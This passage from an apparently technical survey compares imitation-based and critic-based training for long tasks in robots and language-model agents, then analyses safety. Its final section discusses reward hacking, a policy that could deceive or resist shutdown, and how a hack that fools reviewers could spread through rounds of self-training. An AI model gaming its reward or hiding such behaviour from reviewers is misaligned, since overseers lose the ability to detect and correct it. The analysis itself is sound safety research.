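A cloned policy has no value estimates to go wrong, but it has to choose well at every step. If it makes a fatal mistake on 0.1% of its steps, it completes 90% of tasks that last 100 steps, 37% of those that last 1,000 and 2% of those that last 4,000. In practice, many mistakes are not fatal, but they take the agent to states that the log covers poorly, where it is more likely to make another.

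An early mistake also loses more reward in a long task, because more steps remain. If each step earns 1 point until the first mistake and none afterwards, an error rate of 0.01% per step reduces the average total by about 0.5 points in a task of 100 steps and by about 48 points, almost a hundred times as much, in a task of 1,000.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for return conditioning. Compared with a perfect fit to unlimited data, a trained network loses at most

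(C / α) · H² · √(2L)

in return. L measures how far the network's action probabilities are from the frequencies in the log, α is the share of episodes with the requested return from each state, and C limits how much more often the new policy visits a state than the old one did. To guarantee the same percentage of the best return on a task ten times as long, the loss L has to be a hundred times smaller. The guarantee for dynamic programming also contains H², so on this count neither family has an advantage.

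Compounding mistakes may not fully explain why cloning fails on long tasks. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated robot-arm tasks with scripts that imitate the smooth, varied movements of human demonstrators. The scripts produced new demonstrations throughout training, so the data were effectively unlimited. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 actions at once and executed them without new observations did far better.

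A policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make a mistake, which fits the compounding explanation. But another policy in the experiment also chose a new action at every step, using an observation up to nine steps old, and it performed well, though not as well as the 25-action policy. Another possible explanation is that demonstrators follow plans that the current state doesn't reveal. If half of them grip a block from the left and half from the right, a policy that chooses again at every step can keep switching between the two. Park and Levine made their script pick a new plan at every step, so that there was no hidden plan, and the gap narrowed but didn't close. Both explanations seem to be partly right.

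Giving the policy its recent history improved its fit to the data but could make the robot perform worse, even though that history should reveal the plan. In those cases, a developer who chose by training loss would have picked the worse policy.

### Good episodes that almost never occur

Compounding mistakes affect execution. A long horizon also makes it harder to find the good complete episodes that return conditioning relies on. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use an example with a deterministic environment to show how quickly such episodes become rare as the horizon grows.

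The agent first chooses between two rooms. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the good room and 0.5 for each step it stays in the mediocre room. Once it leaves, it earns nothing more. The best plan is to enter the good room and stay there. The behaviour policy picks each room half the time, but it stays for another step 10% of the time in the good room and 50% of the time in the mediocre one.

Earning 3 takes three steps in the good room and six in the mediocre room. The behaviour policy does this with probability 0.1³ = 0.1% in the good room and 0.5⁶ = 1.6% in the mediocre one. Among logged episodes that earned at least 3, the mediocre room is therefore about sixteen times as common, so asking for a moderately high return leads the agent into the wrong room. Only returns above H/2 are impossible in the mediocre room. An episode with such a return requires about H/2 consecutive decisions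 to stay in the good room, so the log needs about 10^(H/2) episodes to contain one, or ten billion for a horizon of 20.

A Bellman backup needs only individual moves. In about one episode in twenty, the agent enters the good room and stays for at least one step, so a log of a thousand episodes contains about fifty examples of staying. A critic can learn from these examples that staying is worth repeating.

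Filtered cloning has the same difficulty as return conditioning, because the share of episodes it would have to keep shrinks exponentially with the horizon. How serious this is depends on the skill of the behaviour policy. If the policy makes the right choice 99% of the time, 37% of episodes with 100 decisions contain no mistake. If it does so 90% of the time, only about one in 38,000 is free of mistakes. Supervised methods can therefore handle long tasks when the data come from a near-expert, but with less skilled data they quickly run out of examples.

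### Distant goals say little about the next move

Conditioning on a goal instead of a return avoids the need for high-return episodes, since every episode reaches some state. But *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (October 2026) reports that a distant goal can give less information about the next action than a near one. Suppose a robot in the log moves three cubes to their places in random order. A goal showing the arrangement after the first move identifies which cube to move, providing about 1.6 bits of information. The final arrangement gives no information about which cube to move first, because all six orders lead to it.

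More generally, the paper proves that if the behaviour policy chooses from the current state alone, a state further in the future never carries more information about the next action than a nearer one. It then limits how much a trained policy's actions can depend on the goal:

E[ D² ] ≤ E[ Δ² ] / (8b²) + I(action; goal | state)

D is the distance between the policy's action probabilities and those of a policy that ignores the goal. I is the information that the goal adds about the action. Δ is the difference between the critic's highest and lowest values for the available actions, and b is the temperature from weighted regression. Cloning has only the information term. Reinforcement learning also has the critic's term, but discounting shrinks that term too. At γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the value by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 steps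 away.

To separate this effect from the difficulty of long tasks, the researchers trained policies on goals at various distances and then tested them with the same planner, which supplied perfect subgoals a fixed distance ahead. As the training goals moved further away, cloned policies got much worse even at reaching the nearby subgoals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning also got worse, but less so, and the amount depended on the training objective. Measurements of the networks showed that their actions depended less on the goal and more on the current state.

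Some policies did well with a mixture that included distant goals, so distance alone is not the cause. The proposed remedy trains the policy to react to state changes the same way as a second policy trained only on nearby goals. This raised the success rate from 4% to 30% with three cubes, but only to 3% with four.

### Long tasks that favour supervised learning

The best-known evidence that supervised methods can handle long horizons is a test called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key at the beginning. Chen and colleagues trained on episodes of random actions and measured how often each method succeeded:

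| Training data | Decision Transformer | Cloning of successful episodes | CQL | Plain cloning | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 episodes | 71.8% | 69.9% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 episodes | 94.6% | 95.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

CQL failed, and ten times as much data did not help. Cloning the successful episodes worked as well as the Decision Transformer, so the transformer's ability to link a reward to a distant cause explains little of its success. Selecting episodes by outcome was enough because the data already contained complete solutions. At a success rate of 3.1%, the agent picks up the key and reaches the door in about 31 of every thousand random episodes.

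The transformer also received the whole episode as input, including whether the agent had picked up the key. If CQL saw only the current room, it may have had the same handicap as on the robot logs with delayed rewards. When Chen and colleagues had the transformer predict the return as well, its prediction changed as the agent picked up the key and reached the door. This is good evidence that supervised learning with a long memory can connect a late reward to an early event, but it doesn't test whether the method can assemble new plans. The two-room example shows how quickly the method would fail if successes were one in a billion instead of one in thirty.

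It is harder to judge which method executes long tasks better. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) argues that value learning can beat cloning, even when both learn from the same expert data, on tasks where only a few decisions are critical. For example, a robot can cross a hall along almost any path but has to steer precisely through the doorway. A critic can learn which of these choices matters, while cloning treats them alike. The paper also argues that value learning from sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning from expert data, especially on long tasks. Noisy data would show the agent what happens after a mistake.

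Other results favor cloning. *MAC-v2* (2026) describes it as a strong baseline that offline reinforcement learning finds hard to improve on when the log consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Bhargava and colleagues found that CQL lost a larger share of its success than cloning did as human demonstrations got longer. These results and the earlier ones can both hold if the critics differed in accuracy. Knowing which decisions are critical is most valuable in a long task, but one-step errors can also accumulate most there, and a critic that misjudges those decisions is no better than no critic.

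## Does the trade-off appear in language models and robots?

Most of the comparisons above used small networks on simulated tasks. Developers of language models face the same choice between copying good behaviour and learning values. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

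Two of the problems that separated the families earlier are much smaller for language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so a correct answer can't be rewarded because of luck in the environment, as the winning gambles were, though it can still follow from faulty reasoning. The state includes every earlier token, so once two answers differ, they never reach the same state again, and a Bellman backup can't join them as it could join the robot's two trips at the lobby. Combining parts of different answers therefore depends on how well the network generalises, with or without bootstrapping. A critic can still help with credit assignment, which is working out which steps in a long answer helped and which did harm.

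### How the methods look in language models

The main methods all sample answers from a model and check them:

- Expert iteration, a form of rejection sampling, keeps the correct answers, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the process with the improved model. This is filtered behaviour cloning on data that the model generates itself.
- Return conditioning labels the steps of an answer as good or bad, trains on both kinds and requests good steps at run time.
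- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy-gradient method mentioned earlier, takes each token's advantage from a critic. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

GRPO computes the advantage of answer i as

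A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and is right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so even the sensible early steps of a wrong answer get −0.58.

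*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that this comparison cancels out the problem's difficulty, which a critic would otherwise have to estimate. But if all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO is essentially REINFORCE with a group baseline and PPO's clipping. Like REINFORCE, it is neither supervised, because it makes wrong answers less likely, nor value-based, because it doesn't bootstrap. The group's average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the problem's value, which the algorithm uses once and discards.

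### Copying correct answers

In 2024, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration, return conditioning and PPO on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For return conditioning, they sampled several continuations after each step and labelled the step good if at least half of them reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer and with at least one of 96 answers:

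| Method | 7B, one answer | 13B, one answer | 7B, any of 96 | 13B, any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| Return conditioning | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |
| PPO | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |

Expert iteration did best after only two rounds and needed about as many samples as PPO. Havrilla and colleagues suggest this is partly because the environment is deterministic, which suits cloning and return conditioning. They also suggest that the models explored little beyond the solutions they could already produce, since the share of problems solved by at least one of 96 answers levelled off early in training. If a model rarely finds new solutions, PPO has few chances to show an advantage.

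Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added GRPO. They tuned each method separately and averaged accuracy over three maths benchmarks. RAFT is their version of rejection sampling, and RAFT++ adds PPO's clipping and a correction for answers that came from a slightly older policy:

| Method | Answers used | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
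|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | all | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | all, with a critic | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | all, relative to the group | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | groups with both right and wrong answers | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and improved faster over the first 100 to 200 iterations. GRPO overtook it later because training only on correct answers quickly made the outputs less varied, so the model found fewer new solutions. This drawback of filtered cloning would not appear with a fixed log.

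Xiong and colleagues' version of REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and used no baseline. When every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, training made them all less likely without showing the model a better one. Most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE came from ignoring such problems, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference. Filtered cloning therefore loses little by discarding wrong answers on short maths problems, where successes are common enough to copy.

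### Repairing the critic for long answers

PPO, the only method with a critic in these comparisons, did poorly. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with GRPO, showed strong reasoning.

*VAPO* (2025), from the company ByteDance, argues that the critic had failed for reasons that developers can fix. Its experiments used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest. DAPO is an improved, critic-free relative of GRPO:

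| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without Monte Carlo targets for the critic | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting bootstrapping to answer length | 45 |

Ordinary PPO collapsed, and the model began to answer without reasoning. One cause was that the critic started as a copy of a reward model that had learned to score only finished answers, so its values for unfinished ones were wrong. Another was the blending parameter λ, which sets how much an estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. With the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the estimate for a token 100 steps earlier. So on long answers, the critic learned almost entirely from its own biased estimates.

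VAPO first trains the critic on answers from a fixed policy. It then keeps training the critic on Monte Carlo returns, so the critic no longer bootstraps. The policy's advantages still use the critic's estimates, but λ rises with answer length, from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000. Three runs each peaked at a score of 60 or 61, and none crashed.

VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO isn't all due to the critic. VAPO also includes a loss that trains the model to copy correct answers, and removing it lowered the score by 6 points. The contest has only 30 problems, and Xiong and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its results were so noisy. But later work also supports using a critic. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found that standard recipes for training critics are often unstable. They used Monte Carlo targets and limited the critic's predictions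 to the range of possible rewards. With one answer per problem, their method matched or beat a group baseline on models from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

### Batch size and the length of the task

Wei and colleagues explain why comparisons between PPO and GRPO disagree. An optimiser needs an estimate of the direction in which to change the policy. GRPO's estimate is noisy, while PPO's is less noisy but biased by the critic's errors. They approximate the expected agreement with the true direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, as

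agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of episodes in an update, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 episodes per update, PPO's agreement is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. More data reduces noise but not bias, so PPO has the higher agreement below 1,500 episodes per update, where the two are equal, and GRPO has the higher agreement above that.

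Longer tasks should favour the critic, because the upper limit on the noise grows in proportion to the horizon. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On a simulated half-cheetah with 5-step episodes, GRPO outperformed PPO with 16 or more episodes per update. With 200-step episodes, the two versions of PPO that bootstrapped less were still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 episodes per update. Only the horizon changed between these experiments, so they are fairly direct evidence that a critic is more useful on long tasks.

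The language-model results follow the same pattern, though less clearly. In maths, GRPO matched the two less bootstrapped versions of PPO at 256 or 1,024 answers per update. For an agent that worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, GRPO matched them only with a batch of 2,048, the largest tested. The agent experiments used a different model and only one training seed, so task length may not explain the whole difference. Critics were worth their extra computation mainly on small budgets, because GRPO needed less computation once its batches were large enough to match PPO.

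### Credit in long agent tasks

Giving every action the same credit is a bigger problem when an agent takes dozens of steps. Suppose a research agent has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. A good search raises the chance to 80%, but a later mistake makes the final answer wrong. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives every action, including the search, an advantage of −0.2. An accurate critic gives the search +0.6 and the mistake −0.8.

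*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO became unstable as such tasks grew longer, with sudden collapses in reward. PPO trained more steadily, but more slowly because its critic needed time to become accurate. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5 ± 3.6 with GRPO and 40.5 ± 1.5 with PPO over three seeds. Here the method with a critic was steadier, contrary to the usual claim. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no such difference in spread.

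The paper's own method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, improves credit assignment without a critic. It uses a text encoder to place actions with similar meanings close together, then gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful episodes. With this method, the larger model averaged 44.1 ± 1.3, or 43.9 ± 0.3 when the successful episodes came from a fixed set. Long tasks therefore seem to require finer credit assignment than GRPO provides, but not necessarily a critic.

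*FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) combines a critic with extra sampling. Its agents periodically summarise their work to save space, and they can restart from each summary. FOCUS starts extra continuations from the summaries where they should reduce the critic's error most. By the paper's formula, if the critic predicts a 90% chance of success and the one observed continuation fails, another sample is worth about fifteen times as much as it would be after a success.

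The algorithm then combines the critic's prediction V with the average result G of n continuations:

refined value = (V + nG) / (1 + n)

If the critic predicts 0.3 and two continuations both succeed, the refined value is (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.77. The advantage of a stretch of work is the rise in refined value from its start to its end. G can include refined values from later restart points, so this critic bootstraps, though over a few long segments instead of thousands of tokens.

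The comparison gave each method the same amount of generated text per update. VinePPO, one of the baselines, estimates intermediate values only by sampling continuations. The scores are percentages for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS | FOCUS minus GRPO, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying legal rules | 45.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 0.6 to 7.7 |
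| Multi-step search | 29.7 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 2.4 to 12.1 |
| Finding the code files to change | 62.1 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | −1.2 to 8.1 |

VinePPO also gives separate credit to intermediate steps, but it scored below GRPO, presumably because it used much of its budget on continuations. A critic can apply what it learns on one problem to others. With a 27-billion-parameter model on the legal tasks, the gain over GRPO shrank to 2 points, and the interval included zero.

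Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls on all three tasks. They increasingly submitted an answer straight after summarising, even when they still needed to read more. *FOCUS* suggests that group credit reinforces early submissions too easily. Agents trained with FOCUS and VinePPO kept using their tools about as much as before.

### From rejection sampling to reinforcement learning

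Some systems use both families, one after the other. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for very long programming tasks. They first had a stronger model, Kimi K3, attempt tasks based on real changes to software projects. They then fine-tuned their own model on the attempts that passed every test and trained it further with GRPO. The resulting agent can work for more than 10 hours and make over 1,000 tool calls.

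This order makes sense because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. With groups of 16, only about 15% contain a success when the success rate is 1%, but 97% contain both when it is 20%. Copying a teacher's successes can raise the model's success rate enough for GRPO to learn from the model's own attempts.

The copying stage also teaches the model whatever traits its filter selects for. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a voice agent in several stages. Filtering whole conversations corrected some bad habits, but a uniform preference for brevity also weakened the agent's ability to use several tools in sequence. A later reinforcement learning stage, with a reward adapted to each type of task, raised task completion from 48% to 73%, with a spread of 5 points across seeds.

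### Are critics returning?

Researchers are using critics again in published work, and longer tasks are probably one reason. Another is that agents finish at very different times, and GRPO can't use a group of attempts until the slowest one is done. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains on each attempt as soon as it ends, which requires a critic because there is no group to compare with. The critic's training was unstable at first, and the fixes included pretraining it on much more data and freezing part of its network.

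*Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced a lighter version of this method, which still used a critic but did not pretrain it. This version did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning but better on agent tasks, although it lagged far behind early in training. The result fits the idea that longer tasks favour critics, but *VAPO* and Qi and colleagues used critics successfully on single-turn maths, and *Marathoner* used GRPO for some of the longest tasks. The quality of the training recipe therefore seems to matter as well as task length.

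A critic's accuracy also limits its usefulness. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that a critic must fit the data well to reduce noise more than the group average does, and proposes starting with the group average and shifting towards the critic as it improves. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), the critic's predictions for partly finished responses differed from the average final reward by a mean of 0.211. Averaging over 16 continuations, with the critic scoring any still unfinished after 10,000 more tokens, reduced the error to 0.065.

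Several of these critics learn from Monte Carlo returns, unlike those in deep Q-learning, so they avoid the feedback that makes bootstrapped values grow. Their success therefore doesn't show that developers have solved that problem.

### A robot that learns from practice

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined a Monte Carlo critic with supervised policy training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for robot arms. Their method, Recap, works as follows:

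1. The robot attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. An operator may also take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns from all the attempts to predict the remaining return. Each step earns −1 and a failure brings a large penalty, so for successful attempts the value is minus the number of steps left. The network sorts observed returns into 201 bins and trains with cross-entropy, the classification loss described earlier.
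3. The program computes each action's advantage from the rewards over the next several steps and the change in predicted value.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. At run time, the robot always receives the positive label.

Suppose the network predicts 600 steps to completion, and 50 steps later it predicts 520. The advantage is −50 − 520 + 600 = +30, because the robot has saved 30 steps compared with its usual progress. If the advantage exceeds the task's threshold, the label is positive.

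This calculation can also provide some stitching, although the critic's targets don't bootstrap. In the delivery robot's second building, trips through the lobby earned either 10 or −1 from that point, so a Monte Carlo critic values the lobby at 4.5. It values the dock at −2. Moving from the dock to the lobby then has an advantage of −1 + 4.5 + 2 = 5.5, while moving to the garage has an advantage of 0. Conditioning on a positive advantage would find the route to the mailroom that conditioning on returns had missed. Like the one-step critics described earlier, this one would still undervalue plans that need many good choices in a row. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function would be better in principle, but they found their critic simple and highly reliable.

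Compared with fine-tuning the same model on demonstrations alone, training on the robots' own experience more than doubled successful completions per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a separate test, two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections taught the robot to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time.

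Unlike filtered cloning, Recap can label a good movement positive even if the attempt later failed, and it also learns from poor movements by training on them with a negative label. Amin and colleagues did not report a direct comparison with cloning only the successful episodes. Their closest test used advantage-weighted regression, which they describe as similar to filtered imitation because it gives much of the data little weight. Trained on the same data for a simpler laundry task, the regression policy had a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly than Recap. PPO also performed much worse than Recap, because it needed very small updates to stay stable on older data.

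Recap updates the policy between rounds of data collection, not after every action. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this lets developers test each new policy on a robot before continuing. It adds that PPO often needs many samples and can be hard to keep stable with large robot models.

### What laboratories disclose

Physical Intelligence published Recap's algorithm and training objectives, and ByteDance published VAPO's main settings and the effect of removing each part. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a language model for coding and search agents, describes the model's asynchronous training system, clipping rule and use of more than 10,000 software-engineering environments. Other disclosures leave out an essential component. For example, the asynchronous single-attempt method depends on a pretrained value model that *Li²SAO* describes as closed-source.

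Much less is public about how the strongest proprietary models were trained. Zhang and colleagues name Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as models that can work for days, and write that developers of such models rarely disclose how they trained this ability. The public language-model comparisons above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether critics, group averages or filtered cloning contributed most to AI agents' ability to complete today's longest tasks.

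## Would supervised improvement make an agent more predictable and safer?

An agent can train without a failed run and still do something harmful that nobody expected. The safety case for supervised methods therefore depends on a separate claim, that an agent trained to copy known behaviour will rarely do anything its developers have not already seen.

The main worry is reward hacking, where an agent gets a high measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent that learned to get a high score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, without ever finishing the race.

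### The argument from imitation

If a program adjusts an image to get the highest possible "cat" score from an image classifier, the result is usually a strange pattern that looks nothing like a cat. If one instead asks a generative model, trained on captioned pictures, for a picture captioned "cat", the result is an ordinary cat. Some AI safety researchers expect a similar difference between maximising a reward and asking an imitator for a high return. Their argument has five steps:

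1. People can demonstrate the task safely, even if they are not very good at it.
2. The demonstrations contain constraints that the reward leaves out. If no demonstrator ever knocks over a vase, the data discourage knocking over vases even if the reward ignores them.
3. A well-trained network reproduces these patterns, and a request for a high return selects the better demonstrations without adding new kinds of action.
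4. Novel acts, including reward hacking, deception and resisting shutdown, therefore stay rare.
5. If the agent later trains on its own episodes in order to surpass the demonstrators, a new strategy starts as a tiny share of the data and takes several rounds to become common. People have time to notice it and correct it.

Step 1 already excludes some tasks, such as managing a power grid in ways no person could. Training on human ratings requires less of people, who only have to judge the result. Steps 2 to 4 describe an agent that can't do much better than its best demonstrators. Step 5 is supposed to remove that limit, but it also moves the agent away from the data that made it safe.

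Proponents of the argument acknowledge several gaps. The network may behave strangely in unfamiliar situations. It may also imitate people by an unfamiliar method, such as planning three moves ahead in a model of the world. A small change to that method could alter its behaviour unexpectedly. Some harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from good behaviour, so it could appear suddenly. After enough training on its own episodes, the agent could come to treat reward hacking as normal. The argument also does not rule out a network that has its own goals and imitates people only during training.

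An agent trained on a fixed log can't break anything while it learns. This is true of CQL, IQL and every other offline method, so it doesn't favour supervised learning.

### Three ways to ask for a high return

How safe the agent is depends heavily on how the operator asks for a high return. The operator can name a fixed target, ask for a return in the top few per cent of those in the data, or weight every episode by the exponential of its return. Suppose that about 90% of logged episodes are ordinary and return 1, about 10% are good and return 2, and one in a million hacks the reward and returns 10. An ideal imitator would then behave as follows:

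| Request | Good episodes | Reward hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target of 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed target of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Top tenth of returns | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Exponential weights, temperature 1 | 23% | 0.7% |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.5 | 1% | 98% |

A fixed target works if the operator knows which returns an honest agent can get. Selecting the top tenth of returns doesn't require this knowledge, and the threshold rises automatically as the agent improves. Exponential weights are much riskier, because even an extremely rare return can dominate if it is large enough. Here, halving the temperature takes the agent from hacking the reward occasionally to hacking it nearly always.

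### What a quantiliser guarantees

A quantiliser is an agent that samples from the best fraction q of a trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with the example of a program that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

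If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, a quantiliser ranks the actions by measured reward, keeps the top fraction q, and divides their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm that the measured reward fails to count, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

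where Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of action a. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the demonstrators. The bound requires no knowledge of which actions are harmful, which is its great attraction.

A smaller q is not always better, because the harm that must be allowed for grows in proportion to 1/q. Suppose the demonstrators score 9 on average and cause 0.2 of harm that the score doesn't count, the top tenth of their actions scores 12, and the top hundredth scores 15. The guaranteed true performance is 9 − 0.2 = 8.8 for copying, 12 − 2 = 10 for the top tenth, and 15 − 20 = −5 for the top hundredth. Carey explains that if actions can be worse than they look but never better, no other way of choosing them offers a better guarantee than a quantiliser with a suitable q.

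A quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of demonstrated actions by measured reward can do serious harm even when the demonstrators' average hidden effect is zero. Suppose nine actions in ten have a hidden benefit of 10 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 90. The average is zero, but the top tenth could consist entirely of the harmful actions. Carey proves that if neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only plain copying has any guarantee. If only hidden harms are limited, either copying or simply taking the highest-scoring action has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

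The guarantee also fails when actions are continuous, such as the force in a robot's joint, and a method puts all its probability on a single action. Each exact value has probability zero in the data, so choosing one makes it infinitely more likely than it was in the data. Carey notes that this includes methods that choose one action to maximise a weighted sum of reward and imitation. By this reasoning, TD3+BC's cloning term keeps its actions close to the logged ones but does not bound harm.

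### The same term limits learning and safety

Return conditioning gives a similar bound if the environment is deterministic. Let α be the share of logged episodes from a given start that achieve the requested return. An ideal policy that conditions on the whole episode so far reproduces those episodes in their logged proportions. Each becomes 1/α times as common as in the log, so expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/α.

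This α is the return coverage from Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem, where 1/α also limited how well the agent could learn. If only one episode in a thousand achieves the requested return, harm could increase up to a thousandfold, and the same rarity makes luck and fitting errors more damaging. An ambitious request therefore reduces both reliability and safety.

In a random environment the bound can fail, because bad luck partway through an episode can make an ordinary requested return rare. Suppose about half of the delivery robot's logged trips achieve the requested return, so under the bound harm should at most double. In 1% of trips a cart blocks the corridor, and only one in 1,000 of those trips still achieves the return, by forcing a fire door. The robot therefore forces the door in one logged trip in 100,000. A robot that keeps conditioning on the original request will force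 it whenever a cart blocks the corridor, which is one trip in 100, or 1,000 times as often as in the log. The program could avoid this by lowering the request or stopping when too few logged episodes support it.

If no logged episode supports the request, there is no bound, because the data don't determine what the network does. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that a model known only to have been trained on prediction could behave arbitrarily outside its training distribution. Image generators given gibberish still tend to produce normal-looking pictures, which is weak evidence that the results are often mild. Requesting a percentile of the logged returns is safer than requesting a number the operator makes up, though the agent may still reach a state from which that return was never achieved.

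### How the bound erodes

The bound applies to one round of selection. If an agent repeatedly trains on the best tenth of its own episodes, each round allows another factor of 10, and five rounds allow a factor of 100,000. A reward hack that always lands in the top tenth will grow exactly this fast. Suppose it starts at one episode in a million, and reviewers inspect 1,000 random episodes after each round:

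| Rounds of selection | Share of episodes with the hack | Chance that the reviewers' sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 | nearly 100% |

The fifth step of the argument from imitation is therefore partly right. The reviewers would very probably encounter the hack before it dominated, but they would have only a round or two to act. They would also have to recognise it as a hack, and one that works by fooling the reviewers would look to them like a good episode.

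One proposed safeguard is to draw half of every training set from the original demonstrations. The hack's share would then grow about fivefold per round instead of tenfold, reach 0.35% after five rounds, and never exceed about half. This would give the reviewers more time but wouldn't stop the growth.

Selecting actions at every step weakens the bound much faster. If the agent keeps the best fraction q of its actions at each of H steps, an episode can become up to (1/q)^H times as likely. Keeping the better half of the actions for 20 steps can therefore make an episode about a million times as likely. The danger is a harmful plan whose steps are each fairly normal, such as a long series of small purchases that together corner a market.

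This conflicts with long-horizon ability. No logged trip in the robot's second building went from the dock to the mailroom, so a bound relative to whole logged trips would rule out that route. A method that selects individual moves can find the route, but its bound weakens exponentially with the length of the plan. To gain the ability to stitch, the agent gives up the limit on whole courses of action, whether or not it uses a critic.

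*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions without filtering each decision separately. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with a finite number of states, so computing a quantilising policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. But the method needs a model of the environment, and its caution still depends on a trusted reference policy.

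### An optimum shared with reinforcement learning

Exponential weighting has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. Developers who train a language model on human ratings often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the original policy, R(τ) the return of a whole episode τ, and b the strength of the penalty, they maximise

J(π) = E[ R(τ) ] − b · KL(π ‖ β)

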